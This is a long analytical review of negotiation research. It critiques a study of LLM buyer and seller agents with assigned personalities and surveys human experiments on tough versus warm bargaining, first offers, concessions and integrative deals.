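Huang and Hadfi report two figures for assertiveness and joint utility. The main text gives −0.261 for "assertive and aggressive" strategies, while the appendix gives −0.45 for assertiveness and refers to the same chart. They don't explain the difference, but one figure may be for assertive behaviour and the other for aggressive behaviour.

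Both figures are surprisingly large. Joint utility inside the agreement zone ranges only from 0 to 0.25, so a fall of 0.261 is more than the difference between an even deal and one that gives one side nothing. Deals beyond the assumed limits probably account for much of that fall, in which case the coefficient depends heavily on limits that the agents never saw.

The individual coefficients are easier to interpret in dollars. On the item with a list price of $100, a change of 0.1 in either side's utility corresponds to $3.40. If the regressions record each strategy simply as present or absent, which Huang and Hadfi don't specify, the coefficients correspond to these differences in price:

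- Seller's assertiveness: $7.80 higher
- Seller's concession: $3.70 lower
- Seller's empathy: $4.40 lower
- Buyer's assertiveness: $3.70 higher
- Buyer's concession: 30 cents higher
- Buyer's softness: $2 lower
- Buyer's empathy: $1 lower

Huang and Hadfi write that softness and empathy "substantially enhance the buyer's gains", but this overstates gains of $2 and $1, respectively, on a $100 item. They give no margins of error for these coefficients in the text, so the effects of empathy and concession on the buyer's gains may not differ from zero.

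The list assumes that the seller's regression used the seller's strategies and the buyer's regression used the buyer's. Huang and Hadfi don't make this clear, and at one point call the labels the "unified strategies of the players", but the coefficients support the assumption. The two utilities always add up to the same number, so if both regressions had used the same labels from the same deals, each pair of coefficients would be equal and opposite. Instead, assertiveness has a coefficient of +0.23 for the seller and −0.11 for the buyer, and concession is negative for both.

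On this reading, "assertiveness helps sellers and hurts buyers" combines two separate observations. The price tended to be higher when the seller was assertive, and also when the buyer was. Most people would expect the first result, but the second is puzzling if one assumes that the buyer's assertiveness caused the higher price.

### Why the coefficients are not effects

Huang and Hadfi didn't instruct any agent to use a particular strategy. The labels describe how the agents behaved during the conversation, and a buyer's behavior depends partly on the seller.

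Suppose half of all sellers are stubborn and sell the $100 item for $90 whatever the buyer does, while the other half are flexible and sell it for $80. Buyers lose patience with stubborn sellers and become assertive, so seven in ten assertive buyers face a stubborn seller, compared with three in ten of the other buyers. Assertive buyers then pay $87 on average and the others pay $83. The assertive buyers' utility is 0.12 lower, almost exactly the published difference, even though assertiveness did not change any price.

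There is evidence that language models react to each other in this way. In *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) had newer models argue as buyer and seller over a disputed online purchase, and recorded how each agent responded to the previous message. GPT-4o mini answered threats and appeals to rights with competitive messages particularly often, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually tried to calm things down. When a buyer played by a model like GPT-4o mini is assertive, it may mainly be because the seller was.

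Researchers who study other kinds of conversation have the same problem. *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* (Zhang et al., 2020) compared counsellors' behaviour with the outcomes of their conversations. Every comparison of individual conversations was statistically significant, but Zhang et al. call this approach "naive", because the circumstances of a conversation can influence both the counsellor's behaviour and the outcome.

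Personality can also make a strategy's coefficient misleading. Huang and Hadfi found that disagreeable agents used assertive strategies more often. A seller whose prompt contains the word "stingy" may both talk assertively and refuse low offers. Assertiveness would then be associated with a higher price, even though the seller would have held out for that price in any tone. The small advantage of empathetic buyers could arise the same way, since neurotic buyers used more empathy and also conceded less. Huang and Hadfi recorded every agent's personality and could have adjusted for it, but they describe the regressions as aggregated across personalities and products.

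The concession label overlaps with the outcome. A seller who goes from $100 to $90 to $80 has conceded and has also agreed to a low price, so a negative coefficient for sellers is almost guaranteed. The label can also mislead. The speaker's seller conceded $20, opening at $80, proposing to "meet halfway" and settling for $60, but the buyer still paid $10 more than the list price.

The regressions also leave out every failed negotiation, because only a completed deal has a price. Huang and Hadfi report how personality relates to the deal rate, but not how strategy relates to it, so readers can't work out what each strategy earned on average when failed negotiations are included.

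Huang and Hadfi report no comparison of their strategy labels with human judgement beyond their own merging of categories. Kwon and colleagues checked theirs with three human annotators, who first tried to label the messages but agreed so rarely that they switched to marking GPT-4o's labels as right or wrong. The final labels were 81 per cent accurate, but they were chosen from a fixed list with definitions and examples, which is easier than naming strategies freely.

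Even perfectly accurate labels would group together messages that work differently. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) makes the general point that a message's effect depends on its content, on what came before it and on the relationship between the speakers. "I can't go lower" may be a bluff as a first reply and the truth after three price cuts, but it would count as assertive in both cases.

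An experimenter has to assign a strategy to measure its effect. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) proposes setting the warmth and dominance of both agents in advance and pairing every combination, so that neither agent's manner is a response to the other's. Takenami and colleagues assigned a single tactic. They ran negotiations over the same items with and without an instruction to the seller to open above its target price. With a later version of GPT-4, the seller's average utility rose from 0.37 without the instruction to 0.91 with it. Because the experimenters decided which sellers opened high, differences in how stubborn or generous the buyers were can't explain the increase.

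### What the random personalities add

Huang and Hadfi's assignment of personalities has the same advantage. A stubborn seller can make a buyer assertive during the talks, but can't change the adjectives in the buyer's prompt. Differences between agreeable and disagreeable agents are therefore good evidence of the personality instructions' effects, but they don't show which strategy produced those effects.

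Agreeableness had the largest effects. The numbers below are rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no consistent relationship. All are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level except the one for Llama 3 buyers' deal rate.

| Correlation of agreeableness with | GPT-4 seller | GPT-4 buyer | Llama 3 seller | Llama 3 buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own utility | −0.262 | −0.056 | −0.252 | −0.236 |
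| Joint utility | +0.118 | +0.054 | −0.158 | +0.151 |
| Deal rate | +0.052 | +0.065 | +0.121 | +0.055 |
| Number of rounds | −0.223 | −0.136 | −0.151 | −0.177 |

Agreeable agents got worse terms, closed slightly more deals and finished sooner. With GPT-4 the terms were worse mainly for sellers, while with Llama 3 the effect was about the same for both roles. Huang and Hadfi acknowledge that the relationships are mild, and a correlation of −0.262 accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in ranks. But the result for sellers is nearly identical in two models from different companies, which makes it the study's most dependable finding.

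The agreeableness instruction used a list of adjectives that included "generous" at one end and "stingy" at the other, so some sellers did worse because they were, in effect, instructed to give more away. A prompt limited to words such as "trustful" and "moral" would better test whether an agreeable manner by itself costs money.

The results for joint utility are less consistent. Seller agreeableness correlated with higher joint utility in GPT-4, which Huang and Hadfi interpret as cooperative behaviour "that benefits both negotiating parties". The correlation was negative in Llama 3. Huang and Hadfi write that many of the correlations have the same tendency in both models, but don't mention this reversal.

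The formula probably explains this. Lowering the price makes the split more even only if the price was above the middle of the zone, which is $80 for the $100 item. When Takenami and colleagues ran negotiations without special tactics, the average result corresponded to a price of about $82 for GPT-4 and about $76 for Llama 3. An agreeable GPT-4 seller who lowers the price therefore moves towards an even split, while an agreeable Llama 3 seller moves further from it. This would also explain why agreeable Llama 3 buyers, who pay more, had higher joint utility. But it doesn't explain the small positive correlation for GPT-4 buyers, and Takenami and colleagues used a later version of GPT-4, so the explanation is plausible but not certain.

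Huang and Hadfi also report that agreeable GPT-4 sellers had a higher "concession rate", with a correlation of +0.261. Their formula for a seller takes each offer in turn, calculates

log((list price − offer) / (list price − seller's limit))

and adds up the results. For any offer between the limit and the list price, the fraction is below 1 and its logarithm is negative. So each extra offer lowers the score, including an offer that gives more ground. On the $100 item, a seller who offers $95 and then $90 scores −3.14. If the same seller goes on to offer $85, the score drops to −3.96, although the seller has now conceded more. An offer at exactly the list price, such as the iPhone seller's $160, has no score at all because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

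The measure therefore favours short conversations, and agreeable sellers had shorter ones, which may account for some of the +0.261. Their lower utility is better evidence that they made concessions, because utility depends only on the final price.

Huang and Hadfi conclude that their agents' behaviour closely resembles that of human negotiators. They tested no human participants but compared their results with published findings, including Barry and Friedman's 1998 conclusion that agreeableness and extraversion are both liabilities in competitive bargaining. The simulation matches that conclusion for agreeableness. For extraversion, GPT-4's correlations with utility were not statistically significant (−0.025 for sellers and +0.039 for buyers).

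The researchers gave 300 of the agents a standard questionnaire to check that they had taken on their assigned personalities. GPT-4's answers matched the assigned traits well, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.78. GPT-3.5 also did well on the questionnaire, but its assigned traits affected its bargaining much less consistently, so an agent that describes itself as agreeable won't necessarily negotiate that way.

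Later simulations support the result for agreeableness among language models. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) reports that agreeableness moderately reduced the points agents earned in a low-stakes negotiation. Kwon and colleagues reused Huang and Hadfi's personality prompts and found that agreeable agents scored lower with all three models they used, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The second result needs some caution because Kwon and colleagues also made agreeableness affect how much an agent valued an apology, one of the issues in the dispute, so agreeable agents had somewhat different goals.

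Unlike Huang and Hadfi, Kwon and colleagues also had 248 conversations in which people negotiated the same dispute, along with those people's answers to a personality questionnaire. None of the five traits significantly predicted a person's score, so the clearest pattern in the simulations didn't appear when people took the same roles. However, a sample of that size could miss a small effect, and people who call themselves agreeable on a questionnaire differ from models instructed to act agreeably.

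## Does a hard line win a better price between people?

When price is the only issue, people who take a hard line usually get better terms in the deals they complete. The evidence for this is stronger than Huang and Hadfi's coefficients because most of it comes from experiments in which the experimenters decided who would be tough. The experiments also contradict one of those coefficients, since tough human buyers paid less than friendly ones.

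A hard line can also lose deals, and how many depends on what the negotiator is hard about. In the experiments that isolated tone, buyers lost few if any deals by being blunt. Ambitious opening offers lose some deals, and refusing to match the other side's concessions can lose most deals.

### Hard and soft lines across 34 studies

*Being tough or being nice* (Hüffmeier, Freund and colleagues, 2014) pooled 34 studies of distributive negotiations. Hardline negotiators made extreme offers and few, small concessions, while softline negotiators made moderate offers and conceded more. Hardline negotiators got better economic terms across 135 comparisons, but softline negotiators did better across 30 comparisons of socioemotional outcomes, such as satisfaction and feelings about the other side.

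According to level of aspiration theory, toughness lowers the other side's hopes. A buyer who wanted to pay 60 but meets a seller who barely moves from 95 may come to see 80 as a good result. By contrast, graduated reciprocation in tension reduction predicts that a concession reduces distrust and invites one in return. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed this theory in 1962 for easing the Cold War.

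Hüffmeier and colleagues found that hardline negotiators gained most under four conditions:

- They knew the agreement zone. A seller who knows that the buyer can pay 100 can hold out for 95 without accidentally demanding the impossible.
- Their instructions were to maximise their own result. People who expect self-interest from each other may take a concession as weakness and give nothing back.
- The two sides could see each other. A confident face can make a demand more convincing, and people may find it harder to walk out on someone in front of them.
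- The other party was male. This is the hardest condition to explain, and studies with male opponents may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Softline negotiators did best when they accurately matched the other side's concessions, as Osgood's theory predicts. They didn't come out ahead when an impasse was likely or costly, although Hüffmeier and colleagues had expected them to. A soft line should help most in those cases, because a hardliner has the most to lose. The prediction may have failed because researchers often leave impasses out of their averages, which would hide the losses that a softer approach avoids.

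### The same offer in a warm or tough tone

Hardline strategies are mainly about numbers, but wording can also be tough or soft. In *Communicating with Warmth in Distributive Negotiations Is Surprisingly Counterproductive*, Jeong, Minson and colleagues (2019) kept the opening number fixed and changed only the wording. They first asked people to write to someone selling a used iPhone and offer $115, in either a "warm and friendly" or a "tough and firm" style. The warm messages averaged 53 words and the tough ones 38. Warm writers greeted the seller, thanked them and hedged their requests, while tough writers gave more direct commands.

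In the field test, the researchers posed as a buyer and emailed 775 people selling phones on Craigslist, an online marketplace, in 15 American cities. Every email offered 80 per cent of the asking price, in a randomly assigned tone.

| Seller's response | Warm email | Tough email |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the offer | 8.7% | 12.9% |
| Proposed a smaller discount | 22.8% | 17.6% |
| Refused | 14.4% | 24.1% |
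| Didn't reply | 54.1% | 45.4% |

About 31 per cent of sellers offered some discount whether the buyer was tough or warm, so toughness didn't reduce the number willing to bargain. Sellers who offered a discount gave tough buyers an average of 75 per cent of what they asked for, and warm buyers 66 per cent.

The saving was small. The average phone cost $435, so the buyer was asking for $87 off, and nine percentage points of that discount is about $8. Jeong and colleagues put the saving at $35 per phone, which doesn't follow from their figures. They may have applied the difference to the whole price instead of to the requested discount. When sellers who offered nothing are included, the tough wording saved less than $2 per email.

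The laboratory experiment produced a much larger difference. Seventy pairs of people haggled by text chat over an antique sugar bowl, and every buyer opened at $250. Buyers told to be warm paid $397 on average, about 15 per cent more than the $347 paid by those told to be tough.

Buyers earned a bonus for every $10 they paid below $500, and sellers for every $10 they received above $300. If those two figures are the limits of the agreement zone, the average warm buyer had a utility of 0.51 and the average tough buyer 0.77. Huang and Hadfi's formula would then give a "joint utility" of 0.25 at the warm buyers' average price and 0.18 at the tough buyers', although both groups were dividing the same $200.

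Most of the gap appeared in the sellers' first replies. They asked warm buyers for $471 and tough buyers for $414 before any buyer had made a second offer, so only the wording could have caused that difference. The final gap is harder to attribute to wording alone, because buyers chose their later offers, and an instruction to be tough may have made some of them slower to raise their price.

Jeong and colleagues suggest that sellers read politeness as a sign of low dominance, and therefore of dependence on the deal. Outside raters judged the tough messages to be much more dominant, but the researchers didn't ask the sellers how dominant the buyers seemed, so the experiment supports this explanation but doesn't establish it. Sellers reported enjoying the two kinds of conversation equally, which fits less well with another possible explanation, that they gave way to get an unpleasant conversation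 over with.

Most people expected the opposite result. When 103 people rated how likely the buyers' opening messages were to win a substantial discount, they gave the warm ones an average of 2.80 on a five-point scale and the tough ones 1.96. Another 144 people saw pairs of messages, one warm and one tough, and earned money for picking the buyer who had done better. They were right 54 per cent of the time, but would have been right 67 per cent of the time if they had always picked the tough message.

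In both the field test and the laboratory, the tough party was always the buyer, so these experiments can't show whether sellers who write curtly put off customers who could buy elsewhere. The experiments also hid the negotiators' gender. Earlier research found that people penalise women for behaviour seen as masculine, so women whose gender is known may gain less from a tough tone.

One of the authors, Francesca Gino, later faced allegations of data fraud in other papers, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers record who collected the data for their joint papers, her three co-authors state that she didn't collect the data for any of these four studies. Michael Yeomans, one of the three, announced an independent audit of the paper in November 2023.

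### Ambitious opening offers

There is far more evidence on the numbers negotiators propose. In *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues (2025) combined 374 results from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. They preregistered the analysis, filing their plan in advance. The effects below are in standard deviations, which measure how much results typically vary between negotiators.

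| Effect of | On | Average | Corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the first offer | Own terms | +0.42 | −0.13 to +0.32 |
| Opening ambitiously, not moderately | Own terms | +1.14 | +0.32 to +0.56 |
| Opening ambitiously | Chance of a deal | −0.42 | No bias found |
| Opening ambitiously | Other side's satisfaction | −0.40 | −0.34 |

An effect of 1.14 is very large. It means the average ambitious opener got better terms than about 87 per cent of moderate openers. But journals tend to publish striking results more readily than dull ones, which inflates averages of published work. Petrowsky and colleagues used seven methods to look for this bias, and the last column gives the corrected estimates from those that found it and could adjust for it.

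After correction, the advantage of going first may disappear. This is plausible, because a negotiator who goes first can also aim too low. A seller who asks for 80 when the buyer was about to offer 90 has lost at least 10. The case for making an ambitious offer is stronger, though the true effect is probably well below 1.14. The effect also depends on how far apart the experimenters set the two offers. It grew by about 0.045 for each additional 1 per cent between them, so an offer 10 per cent higher should improve the result by about 0.45.

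Petrowsky and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.62 between the size of the first offer and the final terms. This is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the experiments that assigned the opening offer, since a seller with a better product or another buyer waiting will ask for more and also get more. The effects of first offers were generally smaller in negotiations over several issues.

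### How toughness moves the price

One explanation for the effect of opening offers is anchoring, the tendency to give an estimate close to a number one has just seen. People may start from the number and stop adjusting once they reach a value that seems plausible. The number may also bring supporting facts to mind. A buyer who sees a house listed at $750,000 may think of the large garden and oak floors that could justify the price, and so offer more.

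Petrowsky and colleagues tested these explanations in two experiments with 2,121 Americans. In the experiment that involved only a price, 1,052 people played the buyer of a pharmaceutical plant and could pay at most $25 million. The seller opened at $21, $26, $31 or $36 million, then rejected every lower offer and asked for a better one, until the buyer had made four offers. Buyers who faced higher demands made higher offers, as anchoring predicts.

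The buyers' answers to a questionnaire fitted the theory less well. Buyers who faced higher demands said they had thought less about the plant's benefits and felt more comfortable about how far they had moved from the seller's number. Petrowsky and colleagues suggest that an outrageous demand may annoy people too much for them to think about the plant's benefits. People may also be poor judges of how a number has influenced them. The experiment therefore shows that high demands raise offers, but not how much of the increase comes from anchoring.

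A high demand can also work as a signal. If a seller asks for $36 million and seems relaxed about it, the buyer may conclude that another company is interested and that the seller's reservation price is high. A buyer who believes this has to offer more or look elsewhere. The experiment supports this explanation. Buyers saw the more demanding sellers as more powerful, and perceived power accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in final offers explained by the measured mechanisms, the largest share of any. Jeong and colleagues explain the effect of politeness similarly, suggesting that a friendly buyer appears to need the deal.

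Staying firm after the opening draws further concessions, because someone who wants a deal and sees that the other side isn't moving has to close the gap alone. In the plant experiment, the seller's opening demand accounted for 13 per cent of the variation in buyers' first offers and 32 per cent of the variation in their final offers. Part of that increase comes from the experiment's design, because a buyer who faces a demand of $21 million has no reason to offer more than that, while one who faces $36 million can keep raising the offer.

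### How toughness provokes refusal

*A Deep Dive Into Distributive Concession Making and the Likelihood of Impasses* (Mertes, Kunz and Hüffmeier, 2023) measured the downside of holding back concessions. In the study, 173 people in Germany negotiated by chat to buy a factory from a seller who was really an experimenter following a script. The buyers could instead build a factory for €30 million, and the seller had another offer of €12 million, so the agreement zone was €18 million wide. Negotiations started from offers of €11 million and €31 million and lasted up to six rounds.

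Whenever the buyer made a concession, the seller either matched it or conceded a quarter as much. If both sides keep conceding until their offers meet, a seller who matches sells for €21 million, the middle of the zone. A seller who concedes a quarter as much sells for €27 million, because the buyer moves up by €16 million while the seller comes down by €4 million.

Many buyers didn't keep going.

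| Seller's concessions | Negotiations ending in impasse |
|---|---|
| Matched in full throughout | 14.0% |
| Matched for three rounds, then a quarter | 30.2% |
| A quarter for three rounds, then matched | 32.6% |
| A quarter throughout | 68.2% |

By the second round, every buyer had received an offer better than their alternative, yet 63 ended without a deal. The seller's scripted messages were polite and businesslike, so rudeness can't explain the refusals. Buyers who received small concessions became angrier and more inclined to agree with statements such as "My counterpart wanted the negotiation to fail". Both reactions were associated with more impasses, but the experimenters didn't manipulate either one, so they can't show that it caused the refusals.

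Mertes and colleagues expected buyers to react especially badly to sellers who, from the start, broke the social norm of returning favours. Buyers did rate these sellers as more competitive than sellers who began generously and hardened later. But the impasse rates were almost the same, which suggests that the amount conceded mattered more than the order of the concessions.

The experiment probably exaggerates how often toughness would prevent a real sale. Participants received €15 whatever happened, so refusing a profitable deal cost them nothing. A manager with several million euros at stake might be just as angry and still sign. The seller's messages also stated the size of both sides' latest concessions, which made any imbalance easy to notice. Finally, the parties never met, and Mertes and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people reach an impasse less often face to face than by computer.

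In the plant experiment, Petrowsky and colleagues asked buyers how likely they thought an impasse was. Anger was important here too, accounting for 42 per cent of the variation that the measured mechanisms explained, while concern about the buyer's own financial limits accounted for 0.5 per cent. These buyers weren't spending their own money either.

### When a better price no longer repays the lost deals

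The lowest deal rate at which a tougher strategy breaks even is:

break-even deal rate = average gain from the softer strategy, counting impasses as zero / gain per completed deal from the tougher strategy

Suppose the seller of the German factory matches every concession and sells for €21 million. That is €9 million better than the alternative offer of €12 million. With deals in 86 per cent of negotiations, the average gain is about €7.7 million. A tougher seller then needs these deal rates to do equally well:

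| Tougher seller's price | Gain per deal | Break-even deal rate |
|---|---|---|
| €24 million | €12 million | 65% |
| €27 million | €15 million | 52% |
| €30 million | €18 million | 43% |

The seller who always returned a quarter reached a deal only 32 per cent of the time. At a price of €27 million, the seller's average gain is about €4.8 million. Even €30 million, the most a buyer could sensibly pay, wouldn't have made up for the lost deals. The buyer's average gain also falls, from €7.7 million to about €1 million. The joint gain drops from €15.5 million to €5.7 million, entirely because of impasses.

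Sellers who were tough for half the negotiation came close to breaking even. They reached deals about 67 to 70 per cent of the time, so they needed a price of roughly €23 million to €23.5 million to break even. Their final offers averaged about €24 million, including offers that buyers refused. The comparison is approximate because some buyers may have accepted a matching seller's offer before it fell to €21 million.

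The deals lost through an ambitious opening offer are easier to make up for. If moderate openers reach a deal 90 per cent of the time, the average effect that Petrowsky and colleagues found implies that ambitious openers do so about 81 per cent of the time. To come out even, the ambitious seller then needs to gain only 11 per cent more from each deal, which in the factory example means selling for €22 million instead of €21 million. But the estimate of lost deals rests on just seven studies, and an offer far beyond the other side's limit could lose many more.

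The break-even point also depends on how hard it is to find someone else to deal with. Someone buying a common phone can email another seller in a minute, so a refusal does little harm. A company with only one suitable supplier may lose months of production if the deal fails, so it should accept a somewhat worse price to protect the deal.

### What softness can earn later

Softness has a clearer advantage in how people feel afterwards. In Hüffmeier and colleagues' pooled results, the soft line did better on socioemotional outcomes, and Petrowsky and colleagues found that ambitious opening offers made the other side less satisfied. Negotiators who expect to work together, such as an employer and employee discussing salary, may care about these feelings for their own sake.

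A tough tone may be less damaging than tough numbers. In the sugar bowl experiment, sellers who dealt with tough buyers were on average only slightly less satisfied with the price and the negotiation than other sellers, and just as willing to have the same person on their team in future. But with only about 70 sellers, the experiment could easily have missed a drop in satisfaction as large as the one that follows ambitious offers.

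Negotiators who start with a hard line can also calm the other side before the talks end. In the factory experiment, buyers were angrier when the seller began with small concessions, but their anger faded once the seller started matching their concessions. By the last round, they were no angrier than buyers whose seller had matched them throughout. Mertes and colleagues therefore suggest claiming value early and reciprocating later. Their results support this as a way to reduce anger, but starting generously and hardening later led to just as many deals.

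Goodwill is worth money when the parties will deal with each other again. Suppose a supplier gains €9 million a year by charging €21 million, or €15 million by charging €27 million. If the higher price drives the customer away after the first year, the lower price has earned more by the end of the second, €18 million against €15 million. Petrowsky and colleagues cite earlier work by Curhan and colleagues as evidence that satisfaction can affect later cooperation and economic results. But 357 of the 374 results in their analysis come from one-time encounters, so researchers know much more about how toughness changes the first price than about how often it prevents a second sale.

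## Which strategies enlarge the total when several issues are negotiated?

When price is the only issue, taking a hard line can change the total only by causing an impasse. With several issues, the total also depends on which terms the two sides choose, so they can reach a friendly deal and still miss much of the possible value. The evidence suggests that totals are larger when negotiators keep ambitious aims for the whole deal but stay flexible about the terms that would meet them. Conceding equally on every issue tends to add little or nothing, and threats and fixed demands are associated with smaller totals.

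### Why conceding creates no value by itself

In 1975, Pruitt and Lewis devised a buyer-seller task that researchers still use. Acar-Burkay, Schei and Warlop (2020), in *The Best of Both Worlds?*, used a version in which two pharmaceutical companies negotiate the fee, duration and royalty of a patent licence. Each issue has nine possible levels, and each side sees only its own profits.

| One step towards the seller on | Buyer loses | Seller gains | Change in total |
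|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | 100 | 250 | +150 |
| Duration | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| Royalty | 250 | 100 | −150 |

When a buyer moves one step on all three issues, the buyer gives up 500 and the seller gains 500, so the total is unchanged. Much larger concessions don't change the total either.

| Settlement | Buyer | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle level on all three issues | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
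| Seller gives in on everything | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Buyer wins on royalty, seller on fee, middle on duration | 2,600 | 2,600 | 5,200 |
| Buyer wins on fee, seller on royalty, middle on duration | 1,400 | 1,400 | 2,800 |

Two considerate negotiators who compromise halfway on every issue earn a combined 4,000 of the 5,200 points available, no more than if one of them had conceded every issue.

To reach 5,200, the buyer has to concede on the fee but not on the royalty. A buyer who concedes on the royalty out of kindness loses 250 for every 100 the seller gains. So logrolling requires each side to hold firm on what matters most to it.

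### Firm aims and flexible means

Suppose the buyer and the seller each want at least 2,300 from the licence. The middle level on every issue gives them only 2,000 each, so they have to keep looking. If they move the fee two steps in the seller's favour and the royalty two steps in the buyer's, both reach 2,300. A pair content with 2,000 would have stopped before finding this trade.

The buyer can look for it without lowering the target, by offering packages that are equally good for the buyer.

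| Buyer's package | Worth to buyer | Worth to seller |
|---|---|---|
| Fee of 2,100, six years, 6% royalty | 2,300 | 1,250 |
| Fee of 2,600, six years, 4% royalty | 2,300 | 2,300 |

The seller will choose the second package, and from that choice the buyer will learn, without asking directly, that the seller cares more about the fee than the royalty.

This combination of firm aims and flexible means is called "flexible rigidity". *Integrative Negotiation Strategies* uses it and the dual concern model to explain what bargainers need to succeed at integrative bargaining. However, the aims can be too high. No settlement gives both sides more than 2,600, so if each insists on 2,700, they will reach an impasse and get nothing.

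According to *Bargainer Characteristics in Distributive and Integrative Negotiation* (Barry and Friedman, 1998), Pruitt and Lewis also found that, under certain conditions, communication led to integrative agreements more often when the bargainers were good at combining different pieces of information. A seller may hear that the royalty matters most to the buyer and still fail to see that they could accept a lower royalty in exchange for a higher fee.

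### Caring about the other side without giving in

The dual concern model applies this idea to cooperative negotiators. They have to look for trades if they resist yielding, perhaps because they have high targets. Those who yield easily can accept the other side's demands or split everything equally instead.

Morton Deutsch's theory of cooperation and competition gives cooperative motives a larger role, whether or not negotiators resist yielding. De Dreu, Weingart and Kwon (2000) compared the two theories in *Influence of social motives on integrative negotiation*, a meta-analysis of 28 studies. They classified negotiators' motives as prosocial or egoistic and their resistance to yielding as high, low or unknown. Prosocial negotiators were less contentious, did more problem solving and reached higher joint outcomes than egoistic ones, but only when their resistance was high or unknown.

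The same motive had different results depending on whether negotiators were prepared to resist, which is the strongest support for the dual concern model. The results also varied with how researchers recruited participants, how they handled pairs that reached no agreement, and whether the study was published.

Acar-Burkay and colleagues tested motives alone, using instructions that did not mention resistance to yielding. They randomly assigned 216 business students to maximise either their own profit (individualists) or the pair's joint profit (cooperators). Success at the assigned goal improved a student's chances in a lottery for a tablet computer. The students had 25 minutes to negotiate the patent licence and did not know the other side's instructions.

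| Pair | Average joint profit | Share of the 1,200 points available from trading |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 4,482 | 40% |
| Two individualists | 4,484 | 40% |
| One of each | 4,726 | 60% |

Two cooperators did no better than two individualists, even though the cooperators were told to make the total as large as possible. Acar-Burkay and colleagues had expected this because they assumed that people behave as if resistance is low when nobody mentions it. But De Dreu and colleagues found that cooperative motives did help in their "unknown" category. The new experiment is too small to overturn that finding. With 28 pairs in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 260 points either way, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

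Mixed pairs, with one individualist and one cooperator, earned about half a standard deviation more than other pairs. Most of the extra value went to the individualist, who averaged 2,453, compared with 2,272 for the cooperator. Cooperators still did no worse with a self-interested partner than with each other, when they averaged 2,241. The individualist's ambition may have kept the pair from settling too early, and the cooperator's concern for the total may have made a trade easier to find.

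The comparison leaves out two mixed pairs and one pair of cooperators that reached no agreement. If those pairs count as zero, the averages fall to about 4,540 for mixed pairs and 4,328 for cooperators, while individualists stay at 4,484. Mixed pairs still come first, but their lead over individualists shrinks from 242 points to 56. The size of their advantage is therefore uncertain, though three impasses are too few to establish that mixed pairs fail to agree more often.

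### What the pairs talked about

Acar-Burkay and colleagues recorded the negotiations and had coders classify about 14,600 speaking turns. Two coders agreed well on the part they both read (kappas between 0.79 and 0.90). The researchers then compared each pair's joint profit with how often the pair used each of four kinds of talk.

| Kind of talk | Examples | Correlation with joint profit |
|---|---|---|
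| Problem solving | Asking about priorities, proposing trades, making offers on several issues | +0.33 |
| Relationship management | Expressing trust, showing interest in the other company's welfare | −0.09 |
| Compromise | Suggesting the middle, conceding without a return | −0.28 |
| Contention | Threatening to leave, committing to a position, demanding one-sided concessions | −0.37 |

The correlation for relationship management isn't statistically significant. The other three correlations are, and they suggest that unconditional concessions and hard pressure are associated with smaller joint gains.

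These correlations have the same weakness as Huang and Hadfi's coefficients, because the negotiators chose how to talk rather than being assigned an approach. Pairs that can't find a trade may make threats out of frustration, or split the issues equally because time is running out. Some of the difference also follows from the definitions, since a trade needs at least two issues. An offer on a single issue counts as contention, however polite, and an offer on several issues counts as problem solving.

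In the recordings, cooperative pairs didn't use more compromise than the others. They talked more about the relationship than mixed pairs did (11.0 against 8.6 instances per 100 speaking turns) and did less problem solving (7.3 against 9.5). Their disappointing results seem to have come more from searching too little for a better deal than from giving too much away.

### When both sides protect the relationship

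Negotiators may accept a poorer deal to get along. When both sides do this and end up with an inefficient agreement but a good relationship, researchers call it relational accommodation. In *Relational accommodation in negotiation*, Curhan, Neale and colleagues (2008) tested the idea by having strangers negotiate the terms of a job. Some pairs read that the company was egalitarian, and others that it was hierarchical.

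Pairs in the egalitarian company reached less efficient deals but had more relational capital (trust, liking and a sense of having a good relationship). Because the experimenters assigned the company descriptions, existing friendships can't explain the difference. A setting that encourages people to treat each other as equals can apparently make them search less hard for value, even when nobody tells them to concede.

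Curhan and colleagues also found that pairs of women reached lower joint outcomes than pairs of men. They interpret this as a sign that women more often define themselves through their relationships. That part of the study is weaker evidence about softness because the researchers couldn't assign gender, and men and women may have differed in other ways, such as their experience of salary negotiations.

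Some people have this tendency before the negotiation begins. In *Negotiators who give too much*, Amanatullah, Morris and Curhan (2008) studied "unmitigated communion", concern for others that leaves too little concern for oneself. They linked both this trait and anxiety about relationships to economic costs in distributive and integrative bargaining. In the patent task, for example, a buyer who is afraid to insist on a low royalty loses more than the seller gains.

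Friends can have a similar problem. Thompson and DeHarpport found that friends who felt strongly responsible for each other's needs were more likely to divide resources equally. Friends made the best use of their shared interests when they saw the task as a problem to solve and felt about equally responsible for each other. When one felt more responsible than the other, they became much worse at noticing issues on which they both wanted the same thing. Friends therefore don't always understand each other's interests, perhaps because they assume they already know them.

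Softer pairs form better relationships, and these can last. Right after the patent negotiation, Acar-Burkay and colleagues asked each student about trust, satisfaction with the relationship and their impression of the other person, then added each pair's two scores, for a total between 2 and 14. Cooperative pairs averaged 10.6, mixed pairs 10.1 and individualistic pairs 9.2. Seven months later, students who had liked and trusted their counterparts were more willing to negotiate with them again, while the profit they had made didn't predict their willingness. Only 40 per cent of the students answered the later survey, and those with pleasant memories may have been more likely to reply.

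However, a pair doesn't always have to choose between profit and goodwill. Mixed pairs earned more than cooperative pairs, and their relationship scores weren't significantly lower. If cooperative pairs had searched harder for trades, they might have made more money and kept the same goodwill.

### Agreeable people in two kinds of bargaining

Barry and Friedman examined agreeableness in a price negotiation and a negotiation over several terms. Their participants were graduate management students who had answered a personality questionnaire several weeks earlier.

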